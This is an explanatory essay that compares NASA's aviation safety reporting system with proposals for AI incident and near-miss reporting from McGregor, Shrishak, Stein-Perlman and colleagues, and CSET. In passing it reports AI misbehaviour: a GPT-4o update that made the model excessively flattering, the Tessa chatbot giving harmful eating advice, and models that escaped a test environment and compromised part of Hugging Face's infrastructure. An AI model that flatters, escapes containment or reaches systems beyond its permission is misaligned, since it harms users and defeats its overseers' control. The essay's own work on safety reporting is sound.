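# Think-tank proposals for an AI incident reporting system modelled on aviation's ASRS

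## How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a United States programme that lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else in aviation confidentially report mistakes, close calls and unsafe conditions. NASA has run it since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, pays for it and offers limited protection from penalties to people who report. Railways, hospitals and fire services have built their own versions. Between 2023 and 2025, several think tanks and policy groups also cited aviation when they designed reporting systems for artificial intelligence. However, aviation has more than one reporting system, and they work on quite different principles.

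### The crash of TWA 514 and the flight before it

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National, diverted to Dulles airport because of snow. The controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles away and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The side view of his chart gave that altitude for a point six miles from the airport, but the overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for the hills he was crossing. He noticed the higher figure on the way down and decided it did not apply to him. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

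The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found in its 1975 report that a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. They had descended to 1,800 feet some 25 miles out, missed the mountain, and realised their mistake after landing. The crew reported it through an internal programme United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and without fear of punishment. United investigated, spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower, decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent a notice to its own pilots. The notice warned that the words "cleared for the approach" generally put the crew on their own, but there was no channel for passing that warning to TWA.

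Accounts differ on how far news of the event travelled. According to the FAA's case study of the crash, *Boeing 727-231*, it stayed inside United. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a briefing she gave as the programme's director, Connell (2017) said that the FAA had the information at the time but no way to pass it to other airlines. The NTSB's account of the call to the tower probably explains both versions.

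Witnesses told the NTSB that few reports of unsafe conditions came in because pilots and controllers feared punishment. They asked the FAA to set up a system that gave immunity to the person reporting. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the programme's bulletin, likewise presents the problem as missing information. But the NTSB also found that warnings had reached the FAA and done little good. The Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors. A reporting system can get people to report hazards, but it does much less to make a regulator act on warnings it already has. NASA still has no power to make anyone fix the problems its reporters describe.

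The FAA first tried running a reporting scheme itself, starting in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, and for others involved in the same event, unless there had been a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. William Reynard, a later director of ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and controllers were still wary. The offer was broader than the one in force today, so its terms are unlikely to have been the main problem. People did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA had no enforcement role, and its researchers wanted data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary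 of the first quarter, records that ASRS received 1,464 reports in that period, from which staff produced 130 alert bulletins.

### Hazard, near miss, incident

A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Dulles approach had one long before the crash, because pilots and controllers understood a phrase differently and the chart was easy to misread. A near miss, such as United's flight, is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because somebody intervened. TWA 514, which flew into the mountain, was an accident.

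"Incident" has different meanings in aviation and in several AI proposals. Those proposals adopt the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which uses "AI incident" for an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. In aviation, an incident normally falls short of an accident. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed with the White House budget office in September 2025, says ASRS covers incidents, near misses and close calls, and excludes accidents. A system that collects "AI incidents" in the OECD's sense would therefore collect roughly the equivalent of the accident reports that NASA sends elsewhere. The OECD would class most of what NASA keeps as hazards, because it counts near misses as hazards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, separates near misses from hazards.

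### One report, from the form to the bulletin

Suppose a tired first officer lets her aircraft sink 400 feet below its assigned altitude before the captain notices. Nobody is hurt and no other aircraft is near. She fills in the pilots' form on NASA's website, which NASA estimates takes half an hour. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms. Most of the report's value is in the narrative, where she explains in her own words what happened and why. If the captain wants protection too, he has to file separately, as the pilots' association AOPA advises its members, because NASA sends proof of filing only to the person who filed.

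The identification strip is the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps it with the date and later returns it to the reporter as proof of filing.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They first look for anything that ASRS is not allowed to keep. The current edition of the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), requires NASA to pass information about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and information about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. These reports are sent with the reporter's name still on them. Reynard wrote that the staff told the reporter when this happened.

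Her report of the altitude slip stays in the system. The analysts group it with any other reports of the same event, perhaps the captain's and a controller's, and give it a broad classification. According to Connell's briefing, they always fully code reports of near mid-air collisions, flight towards terrain, loss of control, critical equipment problems and critical conflicts on the ground. They choose which of the other reports to code. Fewer than 20 per cent of all reports end up in the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for users of the data.

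If a report is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter. The system is confidential rather than anonymous so that analysts can make these calls, known as callbacks. Once NASA has no more questions, staff return the identification strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, and replace names, companies and aircraft numbers in the text with neutral terms. After a final check of the coding, they destroy the original report, whether paper or electronic, and NASA can no longer identify the reporter. According to the FAA's circular, there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

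If she had described a lasting hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA would also have alerted whoever could correct it. It sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. In 2023, one such notice concerned markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the paint met the standard, but that it would enlarge and move the "X" on a stretch of pavement so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use.

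Connell reported that NASA sent 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 replies. In 21 per cent of the replies, recipients said they had acted because of the alert, and in another 12 per cent they had begun to. In a further 21 per cent, they disputed the facts. Recipients therefore confirmed that roughly 290 alerts, about one in seven of those sent, had prompted action. The true share could be higher, because some recipients may have acted without replying.

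The de-identified record goes into a public database, which has been searchable online since 2006. NASA also publishes a few narratives in CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin it started in 1979. The bulletin prints excerpts from reports on a theme such as icing or time pressure, and NASA says it is read over 1.5 million times a year. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to several larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule and the teamwork training known as crew resource management. NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents any of this has prevented.

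### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA makes two separate promises, and descriptions of ASRS often run them together. Reynard called them "use immunity" and "transactional immunity".

Use immunity applies to the report. A 1979 regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or criminal offences. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for anything that would reveal who was involved.

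Transactional immunity concerns the violation. The FAA may learn of the first officer's slip without her report, from a radar record or a controller, and it remains free to pursue the case on that evidence. If it does, she produces her stamped strip. Under the circular the FAA may still find that she broke the rules, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate, provided that:

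- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or a case that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found her in violation over the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The finding of a violation stands even though the penalty is waived, and it counts towards the five-year condition. A pilot who has used the waiver once therefore cannot use it again until five years have passed, though she can still file as many reports as she likes.

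The exclusions also differ in how much protection they remove. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule loses the waiver, but the FAA still cannot use the report against the pilot unless the act was a crime or led to an accident. Someone who reports an accident or a crime loses the waiver, the bar on the FAA using the report, and confidentiality. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have their own programme.

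Both promises bind only the FAA. The circular offers no protection against an employer or in a civil court. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, legally bars an employer from retaliating against a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger, and Connell's briefing included "whistleblowing reporting system" in a list of what ASRS is not. If a pilot files directly with NASA, her only protection from her airline is that it does not learn her name.

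The waiver was contentious from the start. In July 1979 the FAA narrowed it, with the agreement of the programme's industry advisers. Reynard believed that the broader version would eventually have brought down the system. He wrote that a reporting system could conceivably do without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts. February 2026 was below that monthly level, with 8,846 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, general-aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

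Of the roughly 126,000 ASRS reports a year in the Supporting Statement, airlines forwarded 107,100, or 85 per cent, from their own reporting programmes, so most of these people never opened NASA's form. The founders wanted a channel that bypassed the employer. People can still report directly to NASA, but employers have already seen most of the reports that ASRS receives. The system is cheap to run, with a processing contract that costs about $3 million a year, or about $24 a report.

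These figures cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because accident reports go to the NTSB and never enter the database. They cannot give a rate of near misses either, because reporting is voluntary and depends on whether people have heard of ASRS, how serious the event seemed and whether they think they need the waiver. NASA says in a notice on *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The FAA advises against using them to determine distributions or trends in its notes on the database.

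Changes in the number of reports can be a poor guide to changes in safety. Reports fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic, so the fall is not evidence that pilots became more careful. Controllers' reports rose after they got their own scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which passes reports on to NASA. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) described a far higher volume than controllers had ever sent before. The most likely explanation is that more of them were willing to report. A report can establish that a certain kind of error happens, and often how, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to redraw a misleading chart.

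### Which part of aviation?

Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* (2024), an article on the fiftieth anniversary of the crash, reports that agencies, airlines and manufacturers have since set up scores of mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. ASRS operates alongside these systems without replacing any. The FAA's circular states that reporting to NASA does not exempt anyone from filing reports required by other rules.

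| Scheme | Who supplies the information | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals, by choice | Errors, near misses and hazards | NASA |
| Accident investigation | Investigators, after a notification | Accidents and some other serious occurrences | NTSB |
| Mandatory reporting | Whoever the rule names | Whatever the rule lists | FAA or NTSB |
| Airline safety action programmes | Employees of one airline | Much the same events as ASRS | The airline, under an agreement with the FAA and the union |
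| Voluntary disclosure | Companies, by choice | Their own apparent breaches of the rules | FAA |

The NTSB is the agency most easily confused with ASRS. It sends investigators to the wreckage, determines a probable cause and publishes recommendations, including 14 after the crash of TWA Flight 514. Like NASA, which runs ASRS, it does not regulate aviation. But the NTSB establishes the facts of a known event, while NASA works from one person's account and does not check the facts.

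Airline programmes are the most similar to ASRS. The FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who report through them, and the airline can act immediately on what it learns. NASA's paper on the case for confidential reporting, written in about 2002, described how fear of liability can distort what people say inside a company, and how a company may be tempted to hide information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Unless the company shares its data, the rest of the industry learns nothing, as happened with United's notice in 1974. Voluntary disclosure works differently. Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), for example, manufacturers and holders of design approvals report their own apparent non-compliance directly to the regulator.

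An AI proposal that cites "aviation" may refer to any of these systems. A law that requires developers to report serious harm to a government office resembles mandatory reporting. An AI investigation board would resemble the NTSB, and an internal hotline at an AI company is closest to an airline programme. The record of ASRS is not evidence for any of these three ideas, though each may be a good one.

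### Eight features by which to judge a copy

NASA describes the ASRS as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. These four principles don't cover who reports, what they report, or what happens to the reports afterwards, so a fuller test has eight parts.

1. Reporting is voluntary. Reynard granted that compulsion may bring in more reports, but he expected them to be superficial, because people who have to file tend to fill in the blanks and stop.
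2. The reporters are individuals who do the work, and they write about what they themselves did or saw. Reynard wanted the "why" of an event, and he thought the participants the best source for it.
3. The subject is near misses and hazards, not accidents. Near misses are far more common, the people involved are alive to describe them, and there is seldom a lawsuit to keep them quiet.
4. The operator has no enforcement power. NASA has no licences to suspend, and as it also has no airline to defend, it has little reason to filter what comes in.
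5. Reports are confidential, and staff then strip out whatever could identify the reporter or the company. A promise not to publish names covers only part of this.
6. Reporters get limited immunity. That presupposes a regulator with a penalty to waive. Most people who build AI systems hold no licence that anyone could suspend, so a copy may have to find some other inducement.
7. Experts read every report. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics with more than 600 years in aviation between them. Reynard's staff gave up trying to say which reports were trivial, since several minor ones together could point to a serious fault.
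8. The lessons are public, in a form that other people in the same job will read. Reynard thought that most reporters would stop writing if they saw nothing come of it.

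## The first calls for AI near-miss reporting, 2020–2023

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, was modelled on aviation's accident archive, not on ASRS. It is a free online collection of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, built it for the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profit groups. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that much of airline safety is due to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents, and noted that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. He also drew on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software flaw a number that anyone can cite.

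Aviation's archive contains flight data and the conclusions of expert investigators. McGregor had no investigators, so he used more than 1,000 articles from the popular, trade and academic press and grouped them by event. In one case a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. A company about to launch a translation feature could find that case and decide to label its machine translations clearly.

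The database grew from more than 300 incidents in 2022 (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*) to more than 750 by 2024, but it still depends mainly on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes news and trade media as the main source for both this database and its closest counterpart, the AIAAIC repository. CSET later criticised such collections for relying on news.

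### What news reports leave out

The database's rules admit near misses. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) define an incident in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* as an alleged "harm or near harm event", and their example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) nevertheless wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that such databases do not track near misses. The rules contradict this claim, though it is closer to the truth about what the database contains. Witnesses can see a car run a red light, but if a model behaves dangerously in a company's own tests and engineers fix it before release, there is no victim and usually no article. McGregor noted that the events with the most coverage tend to be the most damaging or sensational.

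The original submission form accepted links to public reports, so an engineer who knew of an unpublished failure inside a company had nothing to submit.

Hazards were also hard to classify. By 2022 the editors had received at least nine reports of Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but they knew of no case in which the software had misidentified anyone. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, "issues", for harms that had yet to occur or come to light, which broadly corresponds to the OECD's "hazards". This gave the editors a place for such reports, but it did not bring in reports of anything journalists had missed.

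Technical causes are the largest gap. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, devised a way to infer them. An annotator reads the articles and records the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same purpose, along with expert knowledge, to work out what technology the system probably used and why it probably failed. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential". That figure includes the labels for purpose. If all of those were "known", roughly three-fifths of the labels for technology and cause were informed guesses.

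Such guesses can miss differences that matter to an engineer. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents involving the same model of car, where one vehicle braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misread a stop sign. Press reports often lack the detail to tell such failures apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need when the system is an AI agent, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser. The list includes logs of all inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools, none of which news-based databases contain.

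Reports from insiders would only partly close the gap. ASRS relies on pilots being able to explain their own mistakes, but AI developers may be unable to explain a model's behaviour in the same way. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company eventually suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery. Logs may also be incomplete or lost, so Paeth and colleagues expect even a mandatory system to work with missing information.

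A news archive also cannot show how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows what share of failures reaches the press. McGregor later made this point in arguing for official data, telling Basu in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that customers trust aviation because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. This is an argument for accident reporting, not for a system like ASRS.

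### Shrishak's case for a near-miss database

Some researchers were already calling for reports of near misses as well as harms. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman included "extensive reporting of failures and near misses" in a list of 15 recommendations. In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), he classed it as a management practice within an organisation, so it did not require anyone outside the organisation to see the reports.

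Kris Shrishak, who worked on privacy and algorithmic decision-making as a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wanted a shared system for reporting AI near misses. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2023, argued that catalogues built from media reports do not prevent incidents. This is a little unfair to McGregor, whose purpose was to prevent repeats, but journalists can report a harm only after someone has suffered it. A near miss, unlike a published harm, can also show how people stopped a serious incident, so that others can copy what worked.

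Shrishak wanted the developers, designers and deployers of AI systems to report, and he proposed aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) named ASRS when it promoted the article in its newsletter. He set out four conditions, which Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quoted at length two months later in *Incident Reporting for AI Safety* (2023):

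- Reporting should be voluntary. Near-miss reports would capture what a mandatory system for serious incidents does not, and people who take the trouble to contribute should be free not to.
- Reports should be confidential. The published version would contain nothing that identified the reporter, who could then admit that a person had made a mistake.
- Reporters should have limited immunity from fines. They would receive proof of submission before the database's staff removed their details.
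- The form should be simple and quick to complete.

The proof of submission works much like NASA's stamped strip. Shrishak also kept the operator separate from the enforcer by calling for a "trusted third party" to run the system rather than a regulator. He did not name an organisation. He argued that a private database would not be enough on its own because it lacks the regulatory support that would give companies a reason to report their own near misses.

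The immunity he proposed is much less definite than the FAA's, with no deadline and no list of exclusions. He also wanted regulators to be "considerate" of someone's past contributions after a serious incident. That seems to go further than the aviation rule, under which an accident removes the protection, but it would give a company's lawyer little to rely on.

It is also unclear whether the reporter is a person or a company. In ASRS, the pilot who made the mistake files the report and holds the licence at risk. At an AI company, the engineer would know what happened, but the employer would normally pay any fine. Immunity from fines would therefore do little for an engineer worried about losing her job. She would have to rely on confidentiality, and colleagues might recognise her from the description of an unusual failure.

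The simple form should bring in more reports, but a short account is unlikely to contain the logs and system details that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary for finding causes. Shrishak's four conditions include no equivalent of NASA's callbacks, though a trusted third party could presumably add one.

### The 2023 report: a duty on developers

*Incident Reporting for AI Safety* appeared in July 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its four authors said they had written it quickly and were not experts. Much of it collects earlier proposals, and its own recommendations are mostly tentative.

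The paper recommended that AI developers report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and to one another, and explain how they had responded. Developers should also share information about security threats, agree on good reporting practice, and let outsiders audit their safety procedures. Because a company can report only what it notices, the paper also recommended that developers test their models for undesirable behaviour and monitor how people use them. It suggested that the industry set up an information sharing and analysis centre, like those that already circulate warnings about cyberattacks, or add an AI branch to the existing centre for information technology.

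Their idea of an incident was too broad for a news archive to cover. Besides harm from released products, it could include surprises during training, such as an unexpected capability, and lapses in a company's security or procedures. In a footnote, they said they were unsure which incidents developers should report, how, or to whom.

The recommendation to report accidents and near misses came from a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which 96 per cent of 51 respondents agreed with it. Yet Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no major AI developer with a policy on incident reporting, though one of them had heard that some companies tracked incidents internally. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which they quote, offers a likely reason, which is that a company that shares an incident suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone benefits. In that paper,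 Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party collect the information under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name. In that respect their plan is closer to ASRS than the 2023 recommendation to governments.

The 2023 report said that governments should make some reporting compulsory and non-punitive. They could also protect companies from liability for some voluntarily reported incidents, and require them to keep certain records so that evidence wasn't destroyed. The report argued for leniency because admitting a failure is normally expensive, which gives companies a reason to hide it. It cited the German car industry as an example of hidden non-compliance. It also described how the FAA had fined companies such as Continental Airlines for violations they had found in their own audits, and realised in the late 1980s that this encouraged silence.

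The Continental episode supports leniency towards companies that report themselves. The authors listed ASRS among the programmes that followed it, but ASRS had already opened in 1976, so the episode cannot explain it. They also acknowledged that critics regard such programmes as a sign that industry has captured its regulator, and that there is some evidence the programmes have not achieved their aims. They concluded from the literature that voluntary reporting can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

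Stein-Perlman and colleagues borrowed a passage on confidentiality from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* proposed that many incidents "could be kept confidential within a regulatory body", which would use them to track harms and close calls. Stein-Perlman and colleagues also wanted some reports kept private because publishing a security weakness before it is fixed could help attackers, and details of certain incidents could advance dangerous lines of research.

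Those are good reasons to keep a report from the public, but doing so does not protect the reporter from the regulator. The FAA's scheme had the same weakness in 1975. Companies might accept reporting to a regulator more readily than pilots did, as they do in the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme. But that programme is for firms that want lenient treatment, and it offers little to an employee who wants to describe a problem her firm would rather keep quiet.

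### Who could punish an AI developer?

A promise not to punish is useful only if whoever makes it has the power to punish, or can bind someone who does. The FAA has that power over pilots, but AI had no comparable regulator in mid-2023. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and Stein-Perlman and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing regulation on AI incident reporting. A data-protection authority could fine developers and a customer could sue them, but the operator of a near-miss database could not have waived the fine or the customer's right to sue.

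Shrishak dealt with part of this problem by asking regulators to honour the proof of submission, since he saw that a private database could not supply the incentive by itself. He did not say which fines they would waive or what the offer would be worth in a country without any. His proposal makes most sense as an addition to a law like the AI Act, with mandatory reports for serious incidents and a protected channel for near misses. Without such a law, he could still have offered confidentiality and a simple form.

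Stein-Perlman and colleagues wrote of sparing companies both fines and serious damage to their reputations, but a regulator can waive only the fines. They also did not reconcile compulsory reporting with a non-punitive system. A regulator could do so by punishing companies that fail to report and treating whatever they disclose leniently, but the paper did not spell this out. One of its footnotes even conflicts with the non-punitive aim, quoting an unnamed expert who wanted litigators to have access to a clear record of the harm that AI models cause. The expert reasoned that fear of blame is mostly what stops companies from releasing unsafe models. A company that expected its incident records to be used in court would have good reason to write as little as possible.

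In 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that if countries introduced penalties for failing to disclose AI incidents, a waiver could encourage companies to report incidents first and classify them later. At least one regulator has since started to receive such reports. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI informed the European AI Office when its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

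## CSET: mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting combined

Georgetown's CSET wanted the United States to require companies to report AI failures instead of relying on journalists to find them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a legal duty to report certain incidents, with two optional channels for whatever the duty missed. Frase led CSET's work on AI assessment and sat on the board of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database. In January 2025 CSET published their second brief, *AI Incidents*, which contains the reporting form. The two briefs make up a single design, which draws much more on crash investigation than on ASRS.

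When Dixon and Frase wrote the first brief, China was the only country in their survey with AI rules in force that covered incident reporting. The European Union, Brazil and Canada had proposals, and the United States had no significant bill. American computer-security law had gone further, with a 2022 act that required operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Dixon and Frase thought AI could follow the same path while the stakes were still fairly low.

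### Three channels

Under mandatory reporting, a law or regulation would specify which organisations must report and which incidents, and a company that failed to report could face legal consequences. Voluntary reporting would let people and organisations in the AI industry report events the mandatory rules don't cover, following published guidelines. Citizen reporting would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

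In their earlier explainer, *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon expected mandatory reporting to produce the most consistent and detailed data. But a mandate requires legislation and can heavily burden small organisations, and companies fear the consequences of what they disclose. Voluntary schemes are more flexible, though companies may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Members of the public are good at noticing unexpected harms, but they can seldom explain the cause and tend to report whatever is in the news.

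A case in a later CSET report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), shows why mandatory reporting might need to be supplemented by reports from the public. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. A duty to report would have achieved little while both believed the system was working, but an outside body that received the complaints might have noticed the pattern.

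Motorists can already report a problem with a car, tyre or child seat on the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which uses these reports to look for defects and start recalls. Dixon and Frase wanted the groups that biased AI systems harm most to help design an equivalent for AI.

The voluntary channel is the least developed of the three. The brief says it would capture incidents the law does not cover, burden companies less and perhaps reduce their resistance to mandatory reporting. These are reasons for a government to offer the channel, but the brief gives companies and engineers hardly any reason to use it.

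### The same minimum for every agency

CSET calls the design "federated". A single authority, such as the federal government, would set minimum requirements, and agencies or private bodies would adapt them to their own fields. A health regulator might add a question about the patient's condition, and a transport regulator might add one about the weather. Both would still record the type of harm the same way, so researchers could combine the data.

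Dixon and Frase use American hospitals to show what happens without such a minimum. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit, publishes a list of serious events that hospitals should report. More than half the states built mandatory systems on it, but some copied the list exactly, others added or removed events, and others wrote their own. The states' figures are therefore hard to combine into a national picture. The two main AI databases had a similar problem because each had its own categories of harm.

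Dixon and Frase made the same objection to a proposal from the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House. In November 2023 the committee had recommended a pilot scheme for reporting "adverse events" involving AI. The scheme concentrated on the most concrete and severe cases, such as deaths, substantial injury or damage, and risks to national security, and would have sent the reports to existing regulators. They objected that some incidents would fall outside every regulator's remit, since the same AI system can serve many purposes. They also thought the focus on tangible harm would exclude common and equally serious harms such as discrimination.

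The first objection is a good one. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to give healthy-eating tips, after it reportedly gave advice that could hurt people with eating disorders. It is far from obvious which existing regulator should have received a report about this. Common minimum requirements would make reports about Tessa comparable with other reports, but somebody would still have to decide where to send them. CSET's design would need a default recipient for products that no agency regulates, and neither brief names one.

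Addressing the second objection would complicate the mandate. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, but it may need months of analysis to establish that a hiring system discriminates. A mandate that covers both would have to specify when the company knows enough to report.

### An outside recipient, a board and a flight recorder

Reports in all three channels would go to an independent body outside the company. Dixon and Frase expressly excluded internal bug trackers and customer complaints collected by companies. A scheme like the one United Airlines ran in 1974 would therefore not count. That exclusion makes sense because the scheme's warning never reached TWA.

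CSET uses "independent" to mean independent of the company, whereas ASRS is also independent of the regulator. CSET's recipient could be a professional association or an oversight body, but it could also be a government agency with the power to fine. Such an agency may suit mandatory reports, though an engineer considering a voluntary one would be in the same position as the pilots who distrusted the FAA's own scheme in 1975.

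CSET proposed an investigation board, modelled on the NTSB, that would look for the root cause of "significant" incidents and recommend changes. The 2025 brief lists possible findings, including how far users had trusted the system, which safeguards had failed and how many people had been exposed. Investigators might also find earlier cases that nobody had noticed or reported.

A board of this kind needs evidence, which aircraft preserve in flight recorders. Dixon and Frase suggested exploring an equivalent for AI, which could save details of the system's surroundings or a "snapshot" of the model's technical data at the time of the incident. Developers would have to build their systems so that investigators could access this data, which would help when developers cannot explain a model's behaviour. Dixon and Frase expected companies to worry about trade secrets and security, and wanted those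 concerns settled early. Users would also have reason to worry, because a recording of a chatbot session would contain everything they had typed.

### Are voluntary reports too few?

The case for mandatory reporting rests mostly on two comparisons. The first comes from New York, where hospitals must report certain events to a state system called NYPORTS. It recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals nationwide, received 176 reports from New York through its voluntary scheme. Dixon and Frase took these figures from *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (Flink, Chevalier and colleagues, 2005).

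The ratio is about 63 to one, but the schemes did not cover the same events. The Joint Commission collected "sentinel events", which CSET's brief defines as those that result in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. According to a trade article, *Sentinel Events*, the scheme excluded all near misses and any medication error that caused neither death nor a major permanent loss of function. CSET does not define New York's "adverse events". The New York events counted were probably a fairly serious selection, since the state's hospitals filed about 30,000 reports in 2002 alone. Even so, the totals do not show how many of the 11,028 the Joint Commission would have accepted.

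Different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The voluntary scheme would also have put hospitals off, because the body receiving the reports controlled their accreditation. *JCAHO Revamps Sentinel Events Policy*, a 1998 article on the rules, describes a "carrot-and-stick approach". Reporting became voluntary, but a hospital ran a greater risk of going on a watch list, and of public disclosure, if the Joint Commission heard about the event from anyone else. The American Hospital Association and other groups objected, and according to *Sentinel events* (1998) their dispute with the Joint Commission centred on confidentiality. The 176 reports are therefore evidence against asking organisations to report their own incidents to a body that has power over them, but provide little evidence about a scheme like NASA's.

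New York hospitals did not report every event under the state's mandate either. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) reports that, in the system's first full year, reporting varied widely between hospitals and regions, and that differences in the hospitals or their patients did not explain the variation. In early 2001 the state ordered every hospital to search the previous two years for events it had failed to report, and allowed hospitals to submit these without penalty during a fixed period. Some of the 11,028 may therefore have come from an amnesty, which is closer to the FAA's approach than to a simple mandate.

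Several smaller pieces of CSET's hospital evidence are weaker still:

- The brief compares 103 "registered providers" in a federal voluntary programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals. Its source for the 103 is a list of Patient Safety Organizations, which are intermediaries that collect reports from hospitals. The comparison does not show how many hospitals took part.
- New York introduced new protocols in 2001 to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop of eight between numbers that small could easily be chance, and both years came after the change.
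- The conclusion links mandatory reporting to a better safety culture and fewer adverse events. One of the two studies behind that sentence concerns England's National Reporting and Learning System, which *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* introduces in a passage about voluntary reporting.

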